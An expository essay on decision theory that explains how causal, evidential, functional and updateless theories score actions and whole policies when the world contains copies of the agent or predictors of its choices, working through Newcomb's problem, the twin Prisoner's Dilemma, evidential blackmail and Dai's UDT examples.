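# How to score a policy when the world contains copies of the agent's decision procedure

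## Policies, histories, copies and predictors

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the results of its choices are uncertain. The usual method is to score each option by its expected utility and take the option with the highest score. This method becomes contentious when the world contains a copy of the agent, or someone who acts on a forecast of the agent's choice. Varying the option may then vary more than the agent's own behaviour, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much of that further change the score should include.

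### The ordinary score

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards. At each step, the agent performs an *action* and then receives an *observation*. A *history* is the sequence of actions and observations up to some point. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every history the agent might face, including histories that never occur. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines the *environment* as a rule that takes a history and an action and gives probabilities for what the agent observes next.

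Together the two rules settle how probable each complete history h is. Call that probability P(h | π), and let U(h) be the utility of h, a number for how good the history is by the agent's lights. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, attach utilities to whole histories in this way so as to admit a wider class of preferences than the standard reward-driven agent has. The score of a policy is then

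V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) U(h)

where the sum runs over all complete histories. To keep such sums finite, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give the agent a fixed lifetime.

As a simple example of the formula, suppose an agent hears a weather forecast and decides whether to carry an umbrella. Half the forecasts are for rain, and both rain and dry forecasts are right 80% of the time. Staying dry without an umbrella is worth 10, carrying one is worth 6 in any weather, and getting wet is worth 0. With two possible forecasts and two actions, there are four deterministic policies. Carrying the umbrella only after a rain forecast scores 7, because the agent gets 6 after a rain forecast and an average of 8 after a dry one. Always carrying it scores 6, never carrying it scores 5, and carrying it only after a dry forecast scores 4.

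The agent could also have waited for the forecast and compared two actions instead of four policies. After a rain forecast, carrying scores 6 and not carrying scores 2. After a dry forecast, not carrying scores 8 and carrying scores 6. Choosing the better action in each case gives the policy that scored 7. The two methods agree because, in an ordinary environment, no policy can make a rain forecast more or less likely. P(h | π) is then a product of one factor for each action and one for each observation, and π appears only in the factors for the agent's own actions.

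The *decision procedure* is the computation that produces the agent's choices. Two different procedures can have the same policy. For example, one program might look up its answers in a table while another works them out each time. A *copy* is another running instance of the same procedure. A *predictor* is any part of the world that acts on a forecast of the agent's choice, whether it gets the forecast by simulating the agent or in some other way.

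### A copy in the environment

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two agents. Alexei plays a video game, which is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, and he can look for the input that gives the best output. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Her action is itself a fact about that world, and because the world is larger than she is, it has room for copies of her. It is therefore not obvious what function she should maximise.

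The difficulty remains even in a formalism designed for several agents. In the formalism Meulemans and colleagues use, each agent treats the policies of all the others as part of its "personal environment" and then faces that environment alone. This is harmless as long as the others' policies stay fixed while the agent considers changing its own, but a copy's policy may not stay fixed.

The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game for two players who each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a single round between two identical deterministic agents, each of whom knows that the other is identical. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

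| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the row player holds the other player's choice fixed, with probability p of cooperation. Cooperating then scores 2p and defecting scores 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so defecting scores 1 more whatever p is. If the two choices instead move together, as they must when both come from one deterministic program, only the diagonal cells can occur, and cooperating scores 2 while defecting scores 1.

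The difference between the two calculations is clearer when the players can randomise. Suppose the policy is to cooperate with probability q, and the copy runs the same policy but randomises independently. If the agent varies its own q and holds the copy's probability of cooperating fixed at p, its expected score is 2p + 1 − q, so raising q by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1. If q varies for both, the expected score is 1 + q, so raising q by 0.1 raises the score by 0.1. The payoffs and the randomisation are the same in both calculations, but in the second the policy enters P(h | π) twice, through the agent's own action and through the copy's, which the first calculation treats as part of the environment.

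Cooperating can also score higher when the copying is imperfect. Soares and Fallenstein mention an opponent guaranteed to take the same action as the agent 90% of the time and the opposite action otherwise. If that figure holds whichever action the agent takes, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperation scores higher when the match rate is above 75%. A player who treats the opponent's action as fixed will still find defection better by 1 at any match rate.

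Decision theorists have long disagreed about which calculation is right. Many accept that a rational agent defects against its perfect copy, since it does better by defecting whatever the copy does. Classical game theory gives the same answer. Soares and Fallenstein disagree, because one agent cooperating while the other defects is not a possible outcome. They do accept the causal calculation for someone who can reprogram one of the two agents after the copying. That person should make it defect, because the other program will stay as it is. Someone writing the program that both will run should make it cooperate. So part of the disagreement is about which of these two situations a deliberating agent is in, which can't be determined from the payoff table.

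### Newcomb's problem

A predictor can raise the same difficulty even when no second player has anything to gain. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) imagined a being with a long record of correctly predicting people's choices, including in the situation the agent now faces. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the being predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. The being has already made its prediction and either filled the opaque box or left it empty. The agent knows all this and may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

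| | Predicted: one box | Predicted: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Yet people who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million, and people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. The problem has the same structure as the game against a copy, with the prediction replacing the copy's move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* credits Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and David Lewis, with observing that a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins is a Newcomb problem for each of them. If the predictor works by running the agent's program, it literally contains a copy of that program.

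Philosophers have not agreed on whether to take one box or both. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both, 21.3% favoured taking one, and many committed to neither.

### Two ways to compute the score

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a student reasons that he should not study, because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. The argument is plainly bad, because studying changes the probability of passing. It has the same form as the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The traditional method of listing states of the world and averaging over them works only if the states are independent of the acts, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes explicit. The two main schools disagree about which kind of independence matters.

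Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), the agent judges an act by what it causes and holds everything else fixed. Everitt and colleagues write the calculation with a hidden state s, which stands for whatever the agent can neither see nor affect, such as the content of the opaque box. The score of act a is Σₛ P(s) u(s, a), where u(s, a) is the expected utility of doing a in state s. The weights P(s) are the same for every act. One way to get them is to draw the situation as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, cut the arrows that lead into the agent's act, set the act by hand, and work out the effects. The act does not cause the prediction, so the opaque box has the same probability p of being full whichever choice the agent makes. With dollars as utilities, one-boxing scores 1,000,000p and two-boxing scores 1,000,000p + 1,000, so the agent takes both boxes. It defects against its copy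 for the same reason. The student still studies, because studying causes passing.

Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), the agent judges an act by its expected utility conditional on doing it. The formula changes only in that P(s | a), the probability of the state given the act, replaces P(s). If the predictor errs with probability ε, one-boxing scores 1,000,000(1 − ε) and two-boxing scores 1,000 + 1,000,000ε. At a 10% error rate, that is $900,000 against $101,000. One-boxing scores higher for any accuracy above 50.05%, which supports the remark by Everitt and colleagues that the predictor need not be much better than random when the stakes are high. The agent also cooperates with its copy. Critics object that conditional probabilities reflect every correlation, useful or not. For example, heads on one toss of a coin of unknown bias is evidence of heads on the next but does not cause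 it. A more technical worry is that P(s | a) is undefined if the agent is certain that it will not do a.

Neither formula includes the agent's program. *Functional decision theory* (FDT) does, because the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. In the game against an exact copy, FDT leads to the same choice as EDT, but it does so because one computation produces both moves. A correlation that arose in some other way would not affect the choice under FDT.

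### What a method of scoring has to settle

A scoring method must specify when the scoring takes place. In *history-level evaluation*, the agent takes the history so far as given and scores the actions now available to it. In *policy-level evaluation*, it scores whole policies by their expected utility, computed before any observation, and a policy with the highest score is *ex ante optimal*. The two agree in the umbrella case because the probability of a rain forecast is one half under all four policies. If the forecaster first predicted how the agent would respond to a rain forecast, and used that prediction to decide whether to issue one, the probability would depend on the policy. An agent that scored its actions after seeing the forecast would then take as given a forecast that its own policy had helped determine, and choosing the best action after each forecast might not produce the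 best policy.

A separate question is what else changes in the *counterfactual*, the hypothetical world in which the agent acts differently. Only the effects of this one act might change, or everything correlated with the act, or the output of the decision procedure everywhere it runs. The game against a copy isolates this question because neither player observes anything before moving.

When an agent chooses its policy and what it treats as changing with that choice are separate questions. Soares and Fallenstein describe a variant of CDT in which the agent ranks complete policies in advance but still treats causally separate computations as fixed. An agent can also wait for its observations and then choose as though every copy that has seen the same things will choose the same way. The names of the theories can therefore mislead, since two people who call their view causal may disagree about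 timing, and agreeing to rank policies in advance doesn't settle what else changes with the policy.

The notation V(π) also assumes that a policy has one score, which is true only if agents with the same policy get the same outcomes. This fails in some environments. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, discusses games in which programs read each other's source code before they move. One of the players is CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is byte-for-byte identical to its own. A second program could give the same reply as CliqueBot to every opponent but be formatted differently. With the payoffs above, an exact copy of CliqueBot earns 2 against the original. The reformatted program also cooperates with the original, but the original defects, so the reformatted program earns 0. Because the same policy has two scores, a programmer could not use a ranking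 of policies to choose which version to submit.

A fairness condition rules such cases out. Roughly, a decision problem is *fair* if its payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do, and not on the procedure that produces its behaviour. The formal version, called *extensional*, requires that any two agents with the same outputs get the same outcome. The words "or would do" allow Newcomb's problem to count as fair. The predictor may read the agent's code, but as long as it fills the box according to the choice it foresees, two agents who would choose alike face the same boxes.

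## Judging each choice after the observations are in

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that uses history-level evaluation judges its options after the predictor has filled the two boxes. Causal and evidential theorists can both reason from this point, but they disagree about whether the agent should count what its act would indicate about the boxes or only what the act would cause.

### The causal case for taking both boxes

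Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* explains that the main argument for taking both boxes is that doing so dominates taking one. The agent's choice doesn't affect what is in the opaque box, and whatever is in there, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. If one option does better in every state of the world, and the choice doesn't affect which state holds, the agent should take that option.

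Kment also gives a related argument that goes back to Nozick. Suppose the agent could look into the opaque box before choosing. It would see $1 million or nothing, and in either case it would take both boxes. Since the agent already knows what it would do with better information, it seems that it should do that. A friend who could see into the box would also want the agent to take both.

Both arguments rely on the premise that a choice cannot change a prediction already made. This premise is harder to state precisely if the world is deterministic, because the agent could then have acted differently only if the past or the laws of nature had been different. On the usual account, the hypothetical world where the agent acts differently matches the real one until shortly before the act, departs from it through a tiny violation of natural law, and obeys the laws afterwards. The contents of the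 box are therefore the same under either choice.

A causal theorist can accept that an agent about to take both boxes has good reason to expect the opaque one to be empty. On this view, the agent has had bad luck with the prediction, and leaving $1,000 behind would not change what was predicted.

A causal theorist can also accept that being a one-boxer is useful. If the agent could turn itself into a reliable one-boxer before the predictor examined it, CDT would favour the change, because it would cause the predictor to put $1 million in the box. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, the disposition brings no further benefit. On this view, whether a disposition is useful to have is a separate question from whether it is rational to act on it. Soares and Fallenstein, critics of CDT, find the same split in a blackmail case, where a causal agent would give in to a threat but would build other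 agents to refuse.

### From the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is so strange that people's intuitions about it may be unreliable. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) therefore starts with a case people agree on and changes it step by step until it becomes Newcomb's problem.

In the starting case, Susan enjoys smoking and believes it is strongly correlated with cancer only because a certain lesion tends to cause both. Neal knows of nobody who thinks she should abstain. CDT also recommends smoking, because smoking has no effect on the lesion. A simple application of EDT recommends abstaining, because smoking is evidence of having the lesion. Evidential theorists usually respond with the "tickle defence", which holds that the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, and that Susan can notice this desire before she decides.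 Once she has noticed it, smoking gives her no further evidence of the lesion.

Neal then changes the case so that this defence fails. Everyone now wants to smoke and knows the facts, and the lesion makes people more likely to use a decision rule, such as CDT, that favours smoking. Susan's desire to smoke is therefore no longer evidence that she has the lesion. Her first evidence is her own choice, so EDT seems to favour abstaining. Neal thinks she should still smoke. He grants that an evidential theorist might disagree, but that theorist would have to explain why it matters whether the lesion affects Susan's desires or her reasoning.

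In the next case, the predictor finds out which choice most people make instead of predicting each person's choice. It fills everyone's opaque box if the majority takes one box, and nobody's otherwise. Suppose participants know that 80% of people make the same choice, but not which one. An agent that thinks it is typical, and that starts with even odds, will become 80% confident that its own choice is the majority's. Under EDT, one-boxing then scores $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. But everyone in the same population faces the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, even though one-boxers expect to end up richer.

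In the last case, the predictor again makes individual predictions, but bases them on ordinary statistics. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of participants belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55% do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the second group and for about 14% of the first, chosen at random. It is right about 77% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two. That is far above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to favour one-boxing.

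Neal argues that the agent should take both boxes here. Some mixture of upbringing, reading, genes and so on has influenced both the agent and the people whose choices the predictor studied. If the agent knew the exact mixture, it would be like someone who knows whether she has the lesion, and taking both boxes would clearly be right. Since this holds for every possible mixture, Neal sees no reason for the agent to choose differently when it doesn't know the mixture.

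The example works only if participants lack some information. A participant who knew its own group, and how the predictor treats that group, could work out the odds on the box before choosing. It would then learn nothing new from its choice, and EDT would also favour taking both. Neal thinks a predictor could keep participants ignorant enough, for instance by not revealing the groups.

Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, rejects the last step of the argument. The agent's choice is evidence of what is in the box only until the agent learns about the causes. He says that choosing before and choosing after are therefore different problems, and an agent can rationally take one box before and both after. This position seems consistent to me, and Neal's series of cases does not refute it.

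The position has a drawback when a participant can take a test, after the prediction, that reveals what the predictor responded to. Neal finds it irrational to pay for a test if one will make the same choice whatever the result, and he thinks EDT would favour paying in the smoking case. In Newcomb's problem, however, an evidential agent would turn down even a free test, provided that taking it is not itself evidence about the prediction. With an 80% accurate predictor and even odds that the box is full, taking the test and then both boxes is worth $501,000, while one-boxing without the test is worth $800,000. Refusing free and relevant information is at least as awkward for EDT as paying for information that would not change the choice.

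Neal reaches a different answer for a predictor that is almost never wrong. He argues that an accuracy such as 99.99% would require a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts, and he assumes that the simulation would be conscious. If the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation, and cares what the real participant receives, even CDT recommends taking one box, because the agent's choice may determine whether the predictor fills that box. People who find one-boxing obvious may therefore be imagining a predictor this accurate, for which CDT also recommends one-boxing. Neal's conclusions are about human participants, and he leaves open whether they apply to a program that a predictor could copy exactly.

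### A causal agent that can rewrite itself

Exact copies are central to an objection that Soares and Fallenstein raise against CDT. Their case has four steps and uses the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs given earlier:

1. The agent has a chance to rewrite its decision procedure.
2. Someone copies the agent.
3. Each of the two resulting agents has a chance to rewrite itself.
4. The two agents play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other.

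At step 1, a causal agent rewrites itself to cooperate. Both players will run whatever program it leaves in place, so the rewrite causes both to cooperate and earns the agent 2 instead of 1. The new program must also keep itself unchanged at step 3, because an agent that still reasoned causally would switch back to defecting.

Suppose the agent misses its chance to rewrite itself at step 1. At step 3, each copy treats the other's decision as independent of its own, so defecting scores 1 more than cooperating, as before. Neither copy rewrites itself, and both earn 1. By its own calculations, the agent would give up as much as 1 to get the rewrite at step 1 and as much as 1 to avoid it at step 3.

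The agent's preferences stay the same, but the point from which it computes its counterfactuals changes. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that maximising expected utility does not by itself settle which action is best. They also consider it a defect of CDT that a CDT agent would choose to stop using CDT.

A causal theorist can reply that the rewrite determines what two players will do if it is made at step 1, but only what one player will do if it is made at step 3. An agent can consistently pay for an act when it has two good effects and refuse when one of them is no longer available, just as buying fire insurance is sensible before a fire and pointless afterwards. The distinction between acts and dispositions applies here too, since the benefit of being bound to cooperate does not show that cooperating is rational for an agent that is not bound.

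This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it offers little to a programmer choosing which decision procedure to install. If the programmer expects someone to copy the agent, causal reasoning itself favours installing something other than CDT. Soares and Fallenstein find that a causal agent free to rewrite itself would adopt a procedure that does well against copies and predictions made after the rewrite, but that still treats earlier ones as fixed. Two agents with the same preferences could then behave differently towards the same predictor because one rewrote itself a day later.

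### The case for treating acts as evidence

Under EDT, the agent chooses the act that it would be most pleased to learn it had performed. Some of the best support for this comes from bets in which CDT seems to choose a certain loss. Kment discusses one of Ahmed's. The agent is certain that the world is deterministic, and must either raise its arm or keep it down. The payoff depends on whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, guaranteed that the arm would stay down:

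| | Past guaranteed arm down | Past did not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep arm down | $1 | −$10 |

If the agent raises its arm, the past cannot have guaranteed that the arm would stay down, so the agent loses $1. If it keeps its arm down, the past did guarantee this, and it wins $1. CDT, however, uses the same probability c that the past guaranteed this when scoring both choices. Raising the arm scores 11c − 1 and keeping it down scores 11c − 10, so a causal agent raises its arm, which scores $9 more whatever c is, and is certain to lose $1.

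A causal theorist could respond by holding the laws of nature fixed in the hypothetical world and letting the past vary with the act. Kment constructs a similar bet, about what the laws imply, on which this version also fails. He agrees with Ahmed about these bets but thinks that Newcomb's problem supports CDT, so he combines the two theories. The agent scores each option twice, by EDT on the assumption that facts outside its influence determine its act, and by CDT on the assumption that they don't. It then averages the two scores, weighted by how likely it thinks each assumption is. The combined theory gives the same answer as CDT on only some versions of Newcomb's problem.

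Ahmed also answers the complaint that a one-boxer could have had another $1,000. In his "Newcomb insurance" problem, which Neal analyses, the opaque box holds $100 or nothing and the other box is empty. After choosing, but before seeing inside, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. If the predictor is 80% accurate, betting on "right" gains $5 on average and betting on "wrong" loses $5, so both causal and evidential agents bet on "right" at this stage.

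The two choices together are a poor plan by the dominance standard. An agent that takes one box and bets on "right" ends up with $125 or −$75, depending on the prediction. Taking both boxes and betting on "wrong" would have given it $50 more in either case. An agent that takes both boxes and bets on "right" gets $25, but could have had $75 by reversing both choices. Causal agents are therefore open to the same complaint, so the complaint is not a reason to prefer CDT. Neal replies that the problem could arise only with a predictor that simulates thoughts. A causal agent comparing whole plans keeps changing its mind, because each plan looks worse once the agent leans towards it. Ordinary statistics could not predict where it will stop.

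EDT also has trouble with more ordinary choices. Neal imagines a conscientious voter who supports the liberal candidate, although most conscientious people support the conservative. The voter regards their own decision to vote as a sign that other conscientious people will vote, but not as a sign of what anyone else will do. Voting is therefore evidence that the conservative will win, so under EDT the voter should stay at home. CDT may also favour staying at home, but only because one vote is unlikely to matter and voting takes time.

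### Evidential blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein present a case in which treating acts as evidence could be very expensive. An artificial agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company whose stock it holds, and the scandal would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and can predict perfectly whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain letter. The researcher sends the letter only if either there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The letter explains all this and asks for the money.

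Suppose the letter arrives. If the agent pays, there is no scandal, and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal, and it loses $150 million. An agent that conditions on its act therefore pays. A CDT agent refuses, because paying has no effect on whether the scandal has happened.

The cost of paying is clearer from a comparison of the two kinds of agent before any letter arrives:

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
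|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | Gets the letter, pays $100 million | No letter, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Agent that would refuse | No letter, loses nothing | Gets the letter, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

The scandal is equally likely for both agents. The agent that would pay loses $99.6 million more on average because its willingness to pay means it gets a letter whenever there is no scandal.

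An evidential theorist might try the tickle defence again, but Soares and Fallenstein say that this kind of defence does not apply to their case. The defence would be that if the agent can observe its own inclination to pay, the inclination and the letter together may already reveal whether there is a scandal, so paying adds no evidence. But the researcher predicts the agent's final decision, and the inclination does not settle that decision because the agent might still overrule it. Ahmed makes a similar point about the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players may deliberate in the same way and neither can know which decision this will lead to before making it.

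Another reply is to accept the result and borrow the causal theorist's distinction between acts and dispositions. Among agents that receive the letter, those that pay lose $100 million and those that refuse lose $150 million, so paying is the better news. Before the letter, the evidential agent would rather be one that refuses, and would pay up to $99.6 million to bind itself to refusing. This position is no worse than what the causal theorist says about the agent that missed its chance to rewrite itself. It also means that EDT, like CDT, can favour binding oneself in advance against an act it will later favour. An agent that chose its policy before the letter arrived would avoid the loss, but it would no longer be using history-level evaluation.

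The case also needs an extraordinarily accurate predictor. Suppose the researcher is wrong 1% of the time, whichever way the agent would decide. If a refusing agent receives the letter, there may be a real scandal, or the researcher may have mistaken the agent for a payer. Because scandals are so unlikely to begin with, the chance that this agent faces one is only about 28%. Refusing has an expected loss of about $43 million, against $100 million for paying, so even an evidential agent refuses. With these figures, EDT favours paying only if the error rate is below about 0.2%. The need for such accuracy limits how often a blackmailer could succeed, but it doesn't answer the objection to EDT as an account of ideal choice. Soares and Fallenstein are looking for such an account, and they defend using extreme cases for that purpose.

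### Agents that are uncertain about themselves

In the examples so far, the agent knows how its choice is correlated with the rest of the world. Meulemans and colleagues have a theory of how an agent could learn this. They build on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. Standard AIXI updates its beliefs according to how well each environment predicted its latest observation, given its action. Because the action is an input to this calculation, AIXI never treats it as evidence about which environment it is in.

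Meulemans and colleagues replace environments with *universes*. A universe assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its observations, so the agent has to predict its own behaviour. After each action, the agent shifts its belief towards the universes that gave that action a higher probability.

Suppose an agent about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma considers two universes equally likely. In one, each player cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the other, each cooperates with probability 0.1. If the agent cooperates, the first universe becomes 90% likely, and the probability that the other player cooperates becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it defects, that probability is 0.18. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating scores 1.64 and defecting scores 1.36. An agent that did not treat its own action as evidence would put the other player's chance of cooperating at 0.5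 either way, so cooperating would score 1 and defecting would score 2.

Agents can resemble each other because they share an origin, as with two AI systems built from the same base model, or because they separately arrived at similar solutions to a task. Meulemans and colleagues measure this resemblance by how much information the agents' policies share. They prove that an agent whose prior favours simple universes, as AIXI's does, will always expect some shared information between its own policy and its environment. A universe with similar agents has a shorter description than one with dissimilar agents, because the same part of a program can account for several of them.

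Their main result about behaviour is a proof that their agents come arbitrarily close to playing a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, provided that each agent's initial beliefs give some positive probability to the true universe (a condition known as a *grain of truth*). In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are correlated with everyone else's. Under additional conditions, the agents approach an *embedded equilibrium*, in which they respond to the similarities that actually exist and not just to those they believe in. Kalai and Lehrer had earlier shown that, in repeated games, standard Bayesian agents with a grain of truth approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

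A grain of truth is hard to guarantee when agents predict each other. If one agent adds the other's actual policy to the possibilities it considers, its own best policy may change. The other agent then has to add that new policy, which may change its own best policy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a predictor that avoids this problem because it can model universes containing agents that use the same predictor. Their proof concerns idealised agents, so it does not show that any system in use meets this condition.

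The theorems also do not imply that agents will cooperate in general. An agent that recognises its opponent as an exact copy has good reason to cooperate, as under EDT. But the guarantee of some shared information is much weaker than the 75% match rate that cooperation requires with the payoffs above. In an equilibrium based on subjective beliefs, agents can also be wrong about actions they haven't tried. Their predictions become accurate for the histories that occur, so an agent that always defects may learn little about how others would act if it cooperated.

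## Judging whole policies before any observation

An evidential agent that receives the blackmail letter pays $100 million, although it would have paid almost as much beforehand to bind itself to refusing. An agent that evaluates whole policies doesn't need to bind itself, because it already acts as it would have chosen to before observing anything.

An agent that judges whole policies scores every policy, meaning every map from possible observations to actions, with the beliefs it held before any observation. It picks the policy with the highest score and takes the action that policy assigns to what it has actually observed. The observation determines which entry in the policy the agent uses but doesn't change any of the scores. Soares and Fallenstein call this *policy selection*.

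*SUDT*, a simplified formal model of the procedure, starts from a set of possible worlds w with prior probabilities P(w), and a function o(w, π) that gives the outcome of following policy π in world w. The score is then

V(π) = Σ_w P(w) U(o(w, π))

Each world w specifies the facts that don't depend on the policy, such as how a coin lands. The function o(w, π) accounts for those that do, such as a predictor's forecast.

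Soares and Fallenstein argue that policy selection does at least as well as deciding after the observation. An agent that decides afterwards still has a policy, namely the choice it would make after each possible observation. That policy is among the options in policy selection, so the best option scores at least as high. The scores come from the agent's prior beliefs, however, so the argument shows only that the agent, before observing anything, expects policy selection to do no worse.

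### From Gauthier to updateless decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea to the philosopher David Gauthier, who in 1994 advocated making decisions by choosing among overall policies. In 2010 another philosopher, Christopher Meacham, proposed a theory based on *cohesive expected utility*. He thought it a regrettable feature of a decision theory if an agent following it would act differently from how it would have bound itself to act, given the chance. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, gives Meacham's formula as

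EU(π) = Σᵢ Cr(ICᵢ) Σₒ ICᵢ(o : π) U(o)

Each ICᵢ is a possible set of initial credences, which are the probabilities an agent ought to have if it had no evidence. Cr(ICᵢ) is the agent's confidence that ICᵢ is its own set. Meacham uses the colon to leave open whether ICᵢ(o : π) is a causal or an evidential probability. His formula therefore specifies that the agent scores its policies before any observation, but not what else changes with the policy.

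Barnett doubts that anyone can specify these initial credences without being arbitrary. He also thinks that Newcomb's problem calls for reasoning from an earlier time, which is different from reasoning with less evidence.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, reached a similar idea by thinking about programs. He published it as *Towards a New Decision Theory* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009. The name *updateless decision theory* (UDT) came later.

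In Dai's version, the agent is a program S that receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data and returns an output Y. The world is another program, which runs S in one or more places. For each possible Y, the agent works out how the world program would run if S returned Y on input X, then chooses the Y with the highest expected utility. If the agent is unsure which program describes its world, it considers several.

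The agent keeps worlds that X rules out, because a world in which S never receives X may still contain a predictor whose behaviour depends on what S would do with X. If nothing in a world depends on what S would do with X, that world adds the same amount to every option's score and does not affect the choice.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the score of output Y on input X as

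EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) U(E)

where E lists one complete run for each world program. M(X, Y, E) is the probability of those runs if the agent returns Y on input X. Dai assumes that a "mathematical intuition" supplies these probabilities, and he leaves open how it would work.

### Two copies with different labels

Dai's original theory, now known as UDT1, doesn't update on its input, but it still chooses an output for one input at a time. In February 2010 Dai published an example in which this goes wrong. Someone copies an agent and labels the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own label and chooses A or B, without communicating with the other. Each earns $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

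Suppose copy 1 uses UDT1. To score A, it has to judge what the same program would return on label 2 if it returned A on label 1. A and B both score $0 if it assumes the two answers would match, and both score $10 if it assumes they would differ. The options tie in either case, so it might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so neither earns anything.

Dai's corrected version, UDT1.1, scores complete maps from inputs to outputs:

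| On label 1 | On label 2 | Each copy earns |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two of the maps tie for the best score, but both copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way. If they pick the map in the second row, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. In McAllister's notation, UDT1.1 replaces M(X, Y, E) with M(f, E), where f is a whole map. A UDT1 agent could also win the $10 if it happened to have the right belief about what it would do on the other label, but UDT1 doesn't ensure that it does.

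*Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on LessWrong, gives another example, in which an agent using UDT1 can get the worse of two outcomes. The agent sees the result of a coin toss and asks for either $10 or $20. It gets the money only if a simulation shows that it would have asked for the same amount had the coin landed the other way. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that it would have asked for $10 in the other case, and treats that answer as fixed. Asking for $10 then has an expected value of $9, and asking for $20 has an expected value of $2. The same reasoning applies to the other side of the coin, so the agent asks for $10 either way, as it expected. UDT1.1 compares the policies directly and always asks for $20.

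### When the two levels agree

Scoring whole policies is laborious. With ten possible observations and two actions, there are 1,024 deterministic policies but only 20 observation-action pairs, so it helps to know when an agent can choose an action for each observation separately and still end up with the best policy. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Updateless decision theories*, states that the two methods give identical policies in normal problems but may differ in some problems like Newcomb's. They agree if the environment responds only to actions the agent actually takes and the agent forgets nothing.

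Let hₜ be the history before step t, aₜ the action at that step and eₜ the observation that follows. Under these assumptions, the probability of a complete history is a product over all the steps:

P(h | π) = Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) μ(eₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

The environment's rule μ doesn't contain the policy. Now take any history g that the policy has a positive probability of reaching. Every complete history either begins with g or doesn't, so the score splits into two terms:

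V(π) = P(g | π) V(π | g) + R(π)

Here V(π | g) is the expected utility of following π once g has occurred, and R(π) is the contribution of all complete histories that do not begin with g.

Suppose the agent changes its policy only at g and at the histories that continue from g. P(g | π) stays the same because it depends only on choices made before g, and R(π) stays the same because no history outside g uses the changed part of the policy. V(π) therefore changes by P(g | π) times the change in V(π | g). If the agent could do better after g, it could have raised V(π) by planning to do so. An ex ante optimal policy is therefore optimal at every history it reaches.

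The result does not constrain what the policy does at histories it never reaches. If P(g | π) is zero, the policy can contain a bad choice at g without losing any expected utility. Conversely, an agent that works backwards from the last step, choosing the best action at every history, always ends up with an ex ante optimal policy.

Dai's urn example illustrates the agreement. The urn contains five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability p that the ball will be red and scores log p if it is red and log(1 − p) if it is white. Half of all possible orders begin with a red ball, and in 4/9 of those the next ball is also red. The policy's answer after one red ball therefore contributes ½ × [4/9 log p + 5/9 log(1 − p)] to its total score, which is highest at p = 4/9. An agent that updated on the first draw would give the same answer. The factor of ½, which is P(g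 | π), doesn't affect which answer is best.

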